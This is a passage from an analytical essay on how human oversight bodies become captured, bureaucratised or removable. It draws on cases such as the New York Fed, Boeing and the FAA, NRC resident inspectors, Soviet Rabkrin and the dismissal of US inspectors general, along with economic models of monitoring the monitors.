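This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* uses the tapes to ask whether the New York Fed had made the changes that Beim recommended, and finds the answer "not reassuring". The extracts were chosen for an hour of radio from one examiner's recordings at one bank, so they are not a fair sample of how the New York Fed supervises. But Segarra was not the only critic. A senator's opening remarks in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570* refer to troubling reports from several former employees about the New York Fed's examination teams.

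If Segarra's account is right, her superiors had come to see things the bank's way, and they got rid of her because she didn't. A separate reporting line is little help when the people who receive the warnings don't want to hear them.

### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far too few engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees make checks on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees stayed on the company's payroll and worked under its managers. Boeing decided their pay and promotion, so it could influence them without doing them special favours. They also depended on Boeing for information and shared their colleagues' deadlines.

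Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the system considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA approved the aircraft without fully understanding the change.

Capture was only part of what went wrong. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, and an overseer can be deceived without being captured. Some of the engineers also seem to have honestly believed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. There is a serious argument for delegation too, because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than an outsider could, and flying became very safe during the decades in which the FAA relied on them. The weakness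 was that the FAA delegated the checks to people whose careers it did not control, and knew too little to notice what they had missed.

### China's stationed inspectors

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates corruption among party members, keeps groups of inspectors inside central ministries. The heads of these groups have been on the appointment list of the party's Central Committee since 1984, but the inspectors long depended for their offices, pay and benefits on the ministries whose leaders they might have to investigate. In the 2010s the party gave the commission more control over the inspectors' appointments and appraisals, which made their position more like that of the Gujarat auditors under the new rules.

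Some inspectors have themselves been convicted of taking bribes. Mo Jiancheng led the inspectors at the finance ministry when the commission began investigating him in 2017, and a court later convicted him. Liu Yanping, who had held the same position at the Ministry of State Security, received a suspended death sentence for bribery in 2023.

These convictions prove corruption but not capture. An inspector can take money from businesspeople and still inspect his ministry strictly, or be captured by the ministry without taking any money. The cases can also support opposite conclusions about the system, since they show both that the party appointed corrupt inspectors and that it was prepared to punish them. It is hard to know whether the punished inspectors were the worst ones, because a purge and an anti-corruption campaign in China can look much the same from outside.

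### Moving overseers on

Most of these routes take time. Tirole observed that long relationships help people enforce secret bargains, because each side can wait for the other to return a favour. He thought this might explain why organisations use outside consultants and mobile corps of civil servants. Regularly rotating overseers between units serves the same purpose.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978, starting with 20. Congress soon raised concerns that daily contact with plant staff might make inspectors less objective. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, recounts that the NRC limited tours at one plant to three years and planned to put at least two inspectors at every operating site, but lacked the money to do so everywhere.

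The NRC extended the three-year limit to five years in 1981, because mortgage rates were rising and inspectors lost thousands of dollars when they moved house. In 1983 Congress's auditors recommended against any compulsory limit, noting that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant and that forced moves would drive experienced people out. The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984, but in 1988 it went back to a desired maximum of five years. In the late 1990s it planned a trial of seven-year tours, initially as a budget cut that it expected to save $1.75 million. In September 2025 it raised the limit from seven years to ten.

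*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the latest change was made because the posts were hard to fill. One of the commissioners, Hanson, noted in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that inspectors have to live near their plants and that making them move every seven years put people off. According to the NRC, seven resident offices were below 90 per cent of their full strength in 2025. The commissioners also asked for a later assessment of how the change had affected recruitment and retention, but not of how it had affected objectivity.

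There is little evidence on whether rotation prevents capture. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but he had no measurements of objectivity. His staffing figures also suggest that the limit affected few people. In November 1997 the average resident inspector had been at their current plant for 1.36 years and the average senior resident for 2.13. In the fiscal year ending that September, 39 of about 175 inspectors left the programme. Many of them were probably still learning about their plant when they left, long before the limit required them to go.

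If 10 per cent of the overseers who are still loyal come to side with their unit each year (an invented rate), 27 per cent will have done so after three years, 52 per cent after seven and 65 per cent after ten. Short tours therefore look attractive, but the oversight body loses local knowledge each time it moves an overseer.

Suppose an overseer notices half of the serious problems in her first year and all of them after that, and reports honestly until she is captured. At the 10 per cent annual capture rate, with capture always happening at the end of a year, the body learns of an average of 74 per cent of problems if tours last three years, 67 per cent if they last seven and 60 per cent if they last ten. One-year tours are the worst, at 50 per cent. But if only 3 per cent of loyal overseers are captured each year, the body learns of 80 per cent of problems with three-year tours and 83 per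 cent with ten-year tours, and the best length is about six years. The right limit therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody seems to have measured. A body that repeated some of its overseers' checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat, could estimate this rate by seeing whether the gap between the two sets of results widens during a tour.

Rotation also does nothing about some kinds of capture, such as deference that an overseer learns from her own colleagues. It may make a job at the plant more attractive to her if she would otherwise have to uproot her family. In the invented company, an overseer can easily move between units because she keeps her house. But if people throughout the company regard a risk as normal, she will hear the same opinion in every unit.

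The NRC combines its limit with cheaper measures. Inspectors must disclose any earlier relationships with a plant's staff, and the NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that include those staff. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers plants that process nuclear fuel, each resident spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. That may be enough to remind someone that other people do things differently. New residents normally overlap with their predecessors for about three months, which preserves some local knowledge but also lets the old inspector pass on her opinion of which problems don't matter.

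A tour limit is less effective if inspectors can come back, because an inspector who expects to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the plant even in her last month there. Under the fuel-plant rules, inspectors should not normally return to the same facility, even after working elsewhere. For power reactors, the NRC changed its guidance in 2024 to allow several tours at one plant, without requiring a different assignment in between. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the case of an inspector who finished a tour at one reactor site, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the site's operator, and then became resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same operator. The posting broke no rule, but the investigators found the NRC's guidance inconsistent.

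Keeping two overseers in each unit might do more than a stricter limit. At the 10 per cent rate, the chance that both have sided with the unit after seven years is 27 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for one alone, and staggering their tours would ensure that one of them always knew the unit well. The 27 per cent figure is correct only if they change their minds independently, which is an optimistic assumption for two people who share an office. Using pairs would also double the number of overseers in the invented company from fifty to a hundred.

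## How oversight bodies turn into bureaucracies

An oversight body can grow for good reasons, such as putting a second overseer in every unit to guard against capture. Premise 5 is that the body stays small and effective. If this premise fails, it will probably be because of many decisions like this, each of which made sense at the time.

Bureaucratisation of an oversight body can mean that its staff grows, that it puts following rules ahead of getting results, or that it adds checks on its existing checks. These changes often happen together, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

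### Staff, rules and layers

More overseers can check more, but they also have to keep each other informed. Suppose each overseer works 1,800 hours a year and has to spend four of them with every other overseer, comparing cases so that they treat all units alike. Fifty overseers then have about 80,000 hours a year left for checking, and a hundred have about 140,000. The total peaks at around 225 overseers. With 400, it falls to about 82,000 hours, little more than with fifty. A large body can avoid this by dividing into departments whose heads talk to each other, but then it suffers from control loss like any other hierarchy.

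A preference for rules can develop in a body of any size. People start following a rule to serve some purpose, then come to treat following the rule as the purpose. Sociologists call this goal displacement. Suppose one in twenty of the invented company's decisions has a serious fault. An overseer who spends nine hours on each of 200 checks sees ten faulty decisions and might recognise nine of them. If the board judges her by the number of checks, she can do 600 in the same time by spending three hours on each. She then sees 30 faulty decisions, but if a three-hour check reveals only one fault in five, she recognises six, a third fewer than before, even though she has done three times as many checks.

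An overseer need not be cynical to put completing forms ahead of following her hunches. After an accident, she can defend herself much more easily if she completed every form than if she skipped the forms to follow a hunch.

Checks on checks usually grow out of evasion. If the company requires a review of every purchase above a certain sum, some units will split their purchases to stay below it. The oversight body then makes units declare related purchases together. The units spread their purchases over several months, so the body asks for a quarterly summary, and somebody has to check that the summaries are true. Each new check responds to a real evasion, but removing one is hard because people will blame whoever removed it for the next abuse. Each extra reviewer also costs as much as the last but finds far fewer faults. If every reviewer catches 80 per cent of the remaining faults, the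 first finds 80 out of 100, the second 16 and the third about three.

### Lenin's complaint about his inspectors

The Soviet Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, or Rabkrin, is a good test of premise 5 because Lenin thought it was already failing and proposed to rebuild it as a small elite body. According to Baron's *Rabkrin*, the government created it in February 1920 to replace an earlier commissariat, or ministry, for state control. Stalin had run the old commissariat and ran Rabkrin until April 1922.

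In *To Members of the Collegium of the People's Commissariat*, a letter written in August 1922 and published after his death, Lenin (1928) noted that the inspectorate had 8,000 staff. He asked its leading officials whether they could cut it to 2,000 and triple the pay, which would still have saved a quarter of the wage bill. He was as concerned about the inspectors' work as about their number. They investigated individual cases and wrote reports, but they had not reorganised anything, worked out rates of work that other departments could adopt, or studied how much an official could do in a week.

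In notes dictated in January 1923, Lenin (1959) wrote more harshly that the inspectorate's people generally "live on sops from the inspected institutions". He wanted very high salaries to make them independent, and saw that the state could afford this if it employed only a few hundred people. Even at triple pay, the 400 inspectors he soon proposed would have cost no more than 1,200 at the old pay. So he wanted a small body partly to protect it from capture by the institutions it inspected.

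Lenin answered the objection that inspectors would disrupt everyone's work by saying that his inspectors would be unusual people. He pointed to the Commissariat for Foreign Affairs, which had removed most of the old diplomats and chosen its staff afresh, and which he considered the only commissariat that really worked for the new state. He conceded that good character could not replace knowledge of the state machinery, so he expected the work to take many years.

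*Better Fewer, But Better* (Lenin, March 1923) set out how to choose the staff. Several Communists would have to recommend each official, who would then take tests on the state apparatus, management and office routine. Lenin preferred to wait two or three years for good people than to hire in haste, and he warned against inflating the staff figures. He predicted that the opposite rule, hiring in haste, would "force its way through a thousand loopholes".

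### What the party adopted

The party merged the inspectorate with its Central Control Commission in April 1923, as Lenin had asked, and enlarged the commission. Under the rules in Marxists Internet Archive's *On the Control Commissions*, the central commission had started with seven members and three candidates, who each needed at least ten years in the party. *Resolutions and Decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (2022), a collection of party documents with historical introductions, gives a total of sixty members and candidates by October 1923.

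All sixty members of the control commission attended a joint meeting with the Central Committee that month. Trotsky had just written a letter attacking the party's Secretariat, which Stalin headed, and 46 other party members had signed a declaration criticising the leadership. Stalin called the meeting in response and packed it. The Central Committee had only 56 members and candidates, so the commission outnumbered the committee it was supposed to check. Representatives of ten party organisations probably brought the total to about 150. The meeting condemned the declaration and called Trotsky's conduct a serious political error.

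Lenin had suggested such joint meetings because he thought they would weaken the influence of personal factors in the Central Committee and reduce the danger of a split. Nine months later, Stalin used one against his main rival. Getty (1997), in *Pragmatists and Puritans*, counted thirteen joint meetings in the 1920s, at which Stalin's supporters used the commission's votes to increase their majorities over the opposition. The commission was formally neutral, and nobody could sit on both it and a party committee. But its leaders in those years were all loyal to Stalin, and they treated dissent as a breach of discipline, which gave them a reason to act against it.

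The other half of the merged body received a very broad mandate. Its statute of November 1923, translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Rabkrin Established*, listed eleven duties. The inspectors were to examine the budgets of the Union and its republics, assess the heads of state bodies, fight bribery, standardise bookkeeping, study the science of administration and publish what they learned. They could investigate any state body, demand its documents and summon its officials. But they could only propose dismissals, and under a rule added in 1924, disputes the two sides could not settle went to the legislature.

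The central staff stayed small. It numbered at most 513 at the end of 1929, according to *Politics of Soviet Industrialization* (Fitzpatrick, 1983), a draft paper based partly on Soviet archives. This was not far above the 300 to 400 that Lenin had wanted. He had complained about a staff of 8,000, but that figure may have included local inspectors, so comparing it with 513 doesn't show how much the inspectorate had shrunk. The Supreme Council of the National Economy, which ran state industry, had 2,832 people in its central office and nearly 46,000 in its industrial trusts. That made about one central inspector for every 95 administrators in state industry, close to the one in a hundred of the full design, but the inspectors also had to watch the rest of the state.

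Between 1927 and 1930 the inspectors investigated almost every branch of industry. In the spring of 1928 one of the council's deputy chairmen wrote that constant interference from investigating commissions had become a major problem for industrial administrators. Lenin had dismissed roughly the same objection as malicious. The deputy chairman was an interested party, but Fitzpatrick also found that the inspectors' recommendations usually conflicted with the council's plans.

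By then the inspectorate was also drafting decrees on industrial questions, which it sometimes sent to the government in competition with the council's. Baron writes that it played a major role in promoting unrealistically ambitious plans for industry. Late in 1930 its head, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, moved to run the council. An oversight body that helps to write a plan can hardly judge independently whether the plan is sensible.

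In the provinces, local party organisations elected the members of the control commissions, and by the late 1920s the commissions were taking orders from the committees they were supposed to police. In 1934 the seventeenth party congress abolished both the control commissions and the inspectorate with which they had been merged. Baron attributes the end of the inspectorate to a wish to strengthen the economic commissariats, while Getty thinks the party replaced the control commission mainly to take inspection away from local leaders. The explanations are compatible, since they concern different halves of the merged body.

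### Whether anyone tried Lenin's plan

A defender of Lenin's plan can say that the party adopted its outline but left out what mattered, which was inspectors who would question even Stalin. The party put Stalin's allies in charge instead. Lenin had also warned that a half-hearted version would be extremely harmful, so he might have seen the later history as confirming his view.

This defence is only partly convincing. The party carried out the merger, enlarged the commission and kept the central staff small. Lenin had asked for patience, but the merged body had eleven years to prove itself, which seems enough. Its lack of independence was also partly a flaw in Lenin's plan. He wanted the party congress to elect the commission's members, so whoever controlled the congress would control the commission. His strict tests could show whether candidates knew how an office should work, but not whether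 they owed their careers to Stalin.

The plan therefore failed to keep the party's leaders in check. It is harder to say whether a few hundred excellent inspectors could have improved the Soviet administration, because the leadership soon had other uses for them. The case matters for premise 5 because the inspectorate's central office drifted from its purpose even though it was about as small as Lenin wanted, whatever had happened to the total staff.

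### Inspectors who counted expulsions

The Party Control Commission, which took over the party half of the work in 1934, sent its own representatives to the regions. They answered only to Moscow, so local committees could no longer choose their own inspectors. Getty describes one representative, Leonid Paparde, who went to the Smolensk region in 1935. Moscow judged Paparde by how many investigations and expulsions he produced, while it judged the region's party boss by whether he got the flax harvest in and met his industrial targets.

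An inspector in that position has little reason to ask whether a broken rule did any harm. At a meeting of the commission, a representative from Ukraine reported that the director of a state farm had sold 450 of its pigs. Someone asked where the money had gone. The representative replied that it had gone to the farm, but that this did not matter; the issue was who had given the director the right to sell the state's pigs.

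He had some justification. The district party committee, the local council and the district prosecutor had all received pigs from the farm too, which would explain why none of them objected to the sale. Rules on who may sell state property exist partly to prevent such arrangements.

A case from the Stalingrad area is less favourable to the rules. The director of a state farm and the head of a tractor station told the commission's representative that they routinely received orders to build without the materials to do so. The supply office claimed it had none, then offered nails and glass in return for meat, bread and money. The two men could not build without breaking the law, so they broke it. The representative regarded the supply officials as criminals. Punishing them would have enforced the law, but it would not have supplied the materials and might have stopped the building altogether.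 Regional party committees complained, perhaps with some justice, that inspection put them at a disadvantage against regions that were inspected less.

Modern oversight bodies work in far gentler conditions, but many of them also count their own activity. The OECD's *The institutional landscape of regulatory policy and oversight* (2018) reports on a survey of 39 jurisdictions, most of them wealthy democracies. The survey included 70 government bodies that check how well ministries prepare new regulations, for example whether they have properly estimated a rule's costs and benefits. About half of these bodies monitored and reported on their own work in some way, often by counting reviews or interventions. Thorough evaluations of whether the work was effective were scarce. The OECD concluded that there was still very little evidence on whether such oversight improved regulation or people's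 lives.

The figures describe the situation at the end of 2017. A body that counts its reviews may still do them well, and counting them is much easier than finding out how good a regulation would have been without a review. But the count can mislead, because a review that comes too late to change anything adds as much to the total in an annual report as one that stops a bad rule. The OECD found that these bodies tended to intervene late, usually after a ministry had settled on its preferred solution and written a draft.

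### Layers of checking

Control commissions acted as a check on Soviet party committees by hearing appeals from expelled members. Getty reports that in the region around Smolensk in 1931, the regional commission readmitted 55 per cent of those whom local bodies had expelled, and the central commission in Moscow readmitted another 4 per cent. If these decisions were right, the first appeal corrected far more mistakes than the second, though the second mattered a lot to the people it readmitted. A reversal rate of more than half also suggests that the original decisions were careless, and that the party might have gained more by improving them than by adding reviewers.

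The Soviet leadership responded to failures of oversight by adding reviewers. In 1934 Stalin told the party congress that nine tenths of the party's failures were due to the lack of a properly organised system for checking whether people carried out decisions. One control commission had failed, so he created another. In May 1935 the leadership ordered party committees to screen their own members. The Smolensk committees left this to minor clerks, who expelled large numbers of innocent people in batches. The Central Committee publicly censured the region, probably after the control commission's representative had informed on it, and Smolensk had to repeat the screening.

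In Saratov, the regional party secretary ignored a similar complaint from the commission's representative. The party leadership formed another commission to deal with him and sent one of the Central Committee's secretaries to settle the dispute in person. The Saratov secretary protested that the inspectors had become a second centre of power. The extra checks in both regions did protect some people from arbitrary expulsion, but they also added layers of supervision. Committees checked their members, an inspector checked the committees, and senior officials in Moscow ended up checking how a regional leader had treated the inspector.

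The 1923 statute had already made the inspectorate responsible for approving the groups inside each department that were meant to improve its efficiency, and had given it the power to close other inspection bodies whose work was not good enough. Rees (1987), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a history of the inspectorate, describes the many structures that the Bolsheviks built to link party, state and society. Each new structure needed staff, and somebody had to decide where its authority ended. The Party Control Commission spent much of its short life arguing with regional leaders over the limits of its authority, and by 1938 the party had more or less discarded it as an inspection agency.

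### When growth is warranted

An oversight body may also grow because there is more to oversee. If the invented company doubles to 10,000 staff and 400,000 decisions a year but still has fifty overseers, the chance that they check any one decision halves, and the penalty needed to deter a violation doubles. Hiring another fifty overseers would only restore the earlier level of deterrence. The same is true if the number of decisions stays constant but each becomes twice as hard to understand. In either case, a board that refused to let the body grow would be reducing its ability to deter violations.

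Overseers have a lot of influence over how much work there seems to be, because they decide which decisions need review, how thoroughly to examine them and how many complaints to invite. In 1933 the Smolensk control commission and inspectorate processed more than 29,000 complaints from citizens. Officials may have been behaving worse, people may have learned where to complain, or the inspectors may have accepted every complaint. Nobody could have worked out from that number alone how many inspectors the region needed.

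The board would do better to tie the size of the body to facts the overseers do not control, such as the number of products the company releases or customers an error could affect. It should also ask how the overseers spend their time. If the body grows from fifty to a hundred overseers and each still spends 1,600 hours a year on checks, the new people are probably doing what the board hired them for. If the average falls to 800, the company is paying twice as much for the same amount of checking.

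### Caps, expiry dates and measures of success

A limit on staff numbers is easy to understand and hard to fudge, and it forces overseers to choose what to look at. It doesn't limit rules or layers, though, and may encourage overseers to pass their work on to the units. Suppose the oversight body makes each of the company's 500 team leaders fill in a form that takes two hours a week. The forms take up 1,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 25 full-time employees, while the body still has only 50 people. A cap should therefore also count the hours the body demands from everyone else.

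A limit on staff numbers does not limit spending either. Soviet measures of 1923 and 1924 aimed to cut the apparatus of the commissariats by 12 to 40 per cent. Anfertiev (2022), in *Participation of the Control Commissions of the RCP (B)*, found that the payroll doubled instead, because managers and specialists received special rates of pay. This would have disappointed a government trying to save money, but it need not be a bad outcome, since Lenin himself wanted fewer inspectors on much higher pay.

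An expiry date makes overseers justify their work again every few years, but applying one to the whole oversight body is risky, because managers who dislike the body could get rid of it just by letting the date pass. Lenin had complained that people who had not studied the state machinery properly kept reorganising the inspectorate. The inspectorate's abolition did not last, either. The state half of its work passed to a weaker commission, which became a full ministry in 1940. According to *Institutional Change in the 1970s*, Khrushchev modelled a new control committee on the merged body of 1923 when he set it up in 1962, but another committee replaced it after only three years.

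Expiry dates work better for individual rules. If every form and mandatory review lapsed after three years unless someone made a case for keeping it, the overseers could let a check lapse without taking the blame for abolishing it. Some useful rules would disappear by accident, especially those against rare dangers, because three years without an incident is weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary. The body could exempt some of these rules, as long as it kept the list short.

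Measures of success address the preference for rules most directly, but they have to measure the right thing. Rewarding Paparde's expulsions, which were a kind of result, encouraged more of them. Rewarding only those that survived an appeal would have been better, though an inspector could then have improved his record by avoiding difficult cases. Where disasters are rare, a year without one is almost worthless as a measure, because a lazy body will usually have a clean record too.

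Planted faults, which can reveal whether a single overseer has been captured, can also help here. Suppose someone outside the body hides 100 faults of varying difficulty in the company's work each year, and the overseers find 60. Three years later the body has grown from fifty people to seventy, the company has not changed, and they find 58. The drop of two could easily be chance, but the twenty extra people have evidently made little difference to how many faults like these are found. The board can then ask what they are doing. Planting faults costs money, annoys people, and requires someone who knows the work well enough to invent convincing faults and can keep them secret from the overseers. The faults will also resemble dangers that somebody has already thought of.

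## Who oversees the overseers

Somebody has to repeat an overseer's checks, plant faults for her to find and ask whether her department needs seventy people. Premise 6 is that those above the oversight body want it to exercise control, even over them. They may not, because they are also agents with their own interests. They can also take back whatever power they gave the overseers.

### An endless chain of monitors

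The Roman poet Juvenal thought it pointless for a husband to put guards on his wife, because he could not trust the guards either. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) pointed out that if the guards need guards, those guards need guards too, and so on without end.

Overseeing the overseers takes few extra people. At the same ratio of one to a hundred, the invented company's fifty overseers need only half an overseer of their own. The difficulty is that there is always someone at the top whom nobody oversees.

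Adding overseers to the chain may not help much. Suppose an overseer has a 50 per cent chance of being honest if no honest person is watching her and a 90 per cent chance if one is. The person at the top has a 50 per cent chance of being honest, the next one down 70 per cent, the third 78 and the fourth 81. The chance never exceeds about 83 per cent, however long the chain. But if the board found someone completely honest for the top, the next person down would have a 90 per cent chance and the one below her 86, so an extra layer would make things worse. With these figures, it is better to choose the top person well and keep the chain short.

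### Giving the monitor the profits

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed giving the monitor the profits so that she would not need a monitor of her own. They were considering teams whose members can shirk because nobody can tell from the finished product who did what. A monitor who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else loses money if she lets them shirk.

In the working paper *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) pointed out that if a monitor pays workers out of her own pocket, based on her own reports, she gains by claiming that they shirked when they did not. She might refrain from this only if she needed the same workers again.

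The proposal has a worse drawback for an oversight body, because it assumes that profits reflect everything that matters. A product might earn the company $10 million but have a 1 per cent chance of doing $2 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $500 million. The expected damage is $20 million, twice the profit, but the company's share of it is only $5 million. A monitor who kept the profits would be responsible for output, like any line manager, and would approve the product.

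### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz noted that the chain of guards can form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are better than two because, if two guards watched only each other, each could answer a hostile report with one of his own. In the circle, if guard 2 reports guard 1, guard 1 needs guard 3's help to retaliate.

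Hurwicz said that a circle of overseers who check each other works if being watched is enough to keep each of them honest. That is a big assumption, because three overseers who share an office, report to the same boss and miss the same problems will probably approve each other's work.

Hurwicz also thought that some chains of oversight end with the few people he called intervenors, who follow the rules out of conviction and have the standing to make others follow them. Lenin was counting on intervenors when he hoped for inspectors who would question even Stalin. Voters can also end a chain by voting out a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officials, if they hear about it and care.

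Selfish people can sometimes oversee the overseers too. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials advanced their own careers by setting up a sting operation against them. A company has no voters, but it can make somebody's career depend on catching bad overseers.

### Secretly asking people to break the rules

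*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for her own monitoring. She is asked a question to which the principal already knows the answer.

In the working paper's example, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count, and if she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none.

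Suppose Bob would pay $10 to avoid counting the till, and Ann takes money from it one night in ten. She pays him $12 for correctly reporting a match and $110 for correctly reporting a mismatch. If he counts every night, he earns an average of $21.80, or $11.80 after subtracting the $10 he would pay to avoid counting. If he doesn't count, he averages $10.80 by always reporting a match or $11 by always reporting a mismatch, so he chooses to count.

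In general, if counting costs Bob c and Ann takes money with probability m, she has to pay him at least c/m for a correctly reported mismatch and at least c/(1 − m) for a correctly reported match. Rarer tests therefore require a larger reward for reporting a mismatch. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay at least $1,000 for a mismatch instead of $100.

Rahman found similar tests in many places. American airport security adds images of bombs to the screens that baggage inspectors watch, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers. The invented company's board could ask an engineer to skip a required test and see whether the overseer notices. Skipping the test would be a real loss, so Rahman suggested asking for something harmless instead, such as a change in the colour of the engineer's socks, but the overseer might then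 learn to look only for harmless changes.

The contract can also discourage Bob from reporting real theft. If a waiter steals $50 on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting it. He will still report it if he assumes that Ann took the money, but if he realises the waiter did, he does better to keep quiet. In Rahman's model, workers don't cheat on their own account because they expect the monitor to notice. Real workers sometimes cheat anyway, so a board that plants violations should also pay monitors for reporting genuine ones, once somebody else has confirmed them.

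Planting a violation to test an overseer fails if whoever plants it tips off the overseer. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, found that a principal can sometimes make secret deals harder by varying the monitor's rewards at random, so that only the monitor knows how much she gains from being honest.

Nobody tests Ann, the owner, yet the contract depends on her wanting an honest count of violations and keeping her promise to pay for it. A board that would rather not know the count can stop planting violations, and the overseers are unlikely to complain.

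### When more overseers are worth paying for

Many principals cannot plant violations. Voters, for instance, can do little more than see how a policy turned out and dismiss someone. *Oversight and Hierarchies*, a draft paper by Landa and Le Bihan (2015), models a chain of overseers between a principal like this and the agent who does the work. Each overseer decides whether to spend resources on investigating, and then keeps or dismisses the person below. The principal sees only the result and who dismissed whom.

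A single overseer does little good. To give her a reason to investigate, the principal has to keep her only when her decision matches the result, for example when she kept the agent and he succeeded. But this rewards her for predicting whether the agent will succeed, not for recognising effort. Suppose a hard-working agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent of the time in bad ones. In bad conditions he will probably fail however hard he works, so the overseer does better to dismiss him, and he has no reason to work hard.

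Adding a second overseer above the first can solve this. The principal then judges only the second overseer by the result. The first overseer's job depends on whether the second finds out certain facts, which is more likely if the first has investigated. The first therefore has a reason to investigate but gains nothing from keeping or dismissing the agent, so she is free to reward hard work. The solution is rather fragile, because she rewards hard work only as long as nobody gives her a reason not to, and the model leaves out collusion. Under some conditions, adding more overseers can even reduce the total wage bill, because the existing ones need less pay to investigate.

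The principal gains nothing from the chain if the agent already works hard for fear of losing his job over a bad result. Overseers are also useless if they see the result before they decide, because they go along with it. The chain also fails if they can guess the result without investigating, which is a serious problem for anyone worried about rare disasters. If even a careless unit in bad conditions avoids disaster 95 per cent of the time, everyone can safely predict that nothing will happen. In the model, no number of overseers can then get the agent to make an effort. Planted violations help because the board can make them as common as it likes.

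### Authority borrowed from the top

An internal oversight body can usually restrain everyone except the people who give it its power. The chief executive of the invented company can let an overseer halt any of the fifty units, and the unit heads will obey her because he backs her. She has no such backing if she tries to halt one of his own projects.

In the United States, inspectors general look for waste and fraud inside federal agencies. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, which gives them more standing than most internal overseers. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 of them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). TribLive reported that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that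 all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general lost their jobs. The head of each agency under inspection then helped to remove its inspector by cutting off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

In his first term, Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving any reason beyond a loss of confidence. Congress tried to make such dismissals harder in 2022 by amending the law. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and also, in the words quoted by Law & Crime, "detailed and case-specific reasons" for the dismissal. Trump gave neither when he dismissed inspectors general in his second term.

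Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Even if she had, he could have given Congress notice and lawfully removed them 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported that she did not consider the loss of 30 days' work an irreparable harm. By then Trump had nominated successors at four of the eight agencies.

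A rule about dismissing overseers needs a penalty, just like the rules they enforce. The inspectors' dismissal was certain to be detected, but a president who skipped the required notice risked little more than having to dismiss the same people again a month later. The judge postponed deciding whether the inspectors were entitled to any other remedy until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, Trump v. Slaughter.

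In the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court further weakened overseers' protection against removal. It ruled by six votes to three that Congress cannot limit a president's grounds for removing members of independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. PJ Media's *Federal Court Defies Supreme Court, Rules Trump Can't Fire DEI Officers* (2026), a commentary that sides with the president, quotes the main parts of the ruling. A separate case left a narrow exception for officials such as members of the Federal Reserve's board, according to Blaze News' *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office — yet* (2026).

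A requirement to give notice restricts removal much less than a limit on the grounds for it, so Slaughter may not settle the inspectors' case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still lists as ongoing. Courts are still deciding how far the ruling extends. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported in November that an appeals court was considering the removal of members of two obscure government boards. Lower-ranking officials had done better in October, when a district judge upheld the civil service law against the president's claim that he could override it (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If that decision stands, an ordinary investigator may be harder to dismiss than the head of the office.

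Like American presidents, politicians in many other countries choose their overseers. The OECD reported in 2025 that in 30 of 35 countries, parliament, ministers or the prime minister appoint the heads of at least some of the bodies that oversee the civil service. In 31 of the 35 countries, at least one such body can investigate, and in 28 at least one can enforce its decisions. The appointment figure does not show that the heads do what ministers want, because it includes appointments by parliament, which may choose someone whom ministers dislike.

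### Making overseers harder to remove

The OECD regards the length of appointments as one way to balance political choice against independence, although permanent posts are rare where political appointments are common. A fixed term allows an overseer to stay in office longer than the person she offends. If the invented company's oversight body had five heads on staggered ten-year terms, one post would open every two years, and a new chief executive would need at least four years to fill a majority of them. The protection is weaker if a head can be reappointed, because she then has to please whoever makes that decision.

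A fixed term gives an overseer little protection if the chief executive can end it early. Organisations therefore often allow removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty, but somebody has to judge whether the cause is real. If the chief executive does this himself, he can probably find one, since most overseers have missed a deadline at some point. An outside judge is better, but only if he can reinstate the overseer. If he can only award her compensation, the organisation can still remove her by paying it.

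A chief executive who cannot dismiss an overseer can still leave her without staff. The investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident recommended that NASA fund its overseers from headquarters. This stops the programme they check from cutting their funding, but headquarters still can. Overseers can restrain the chief executive only if someone he does not control sets their budget, preferably several years ahead.

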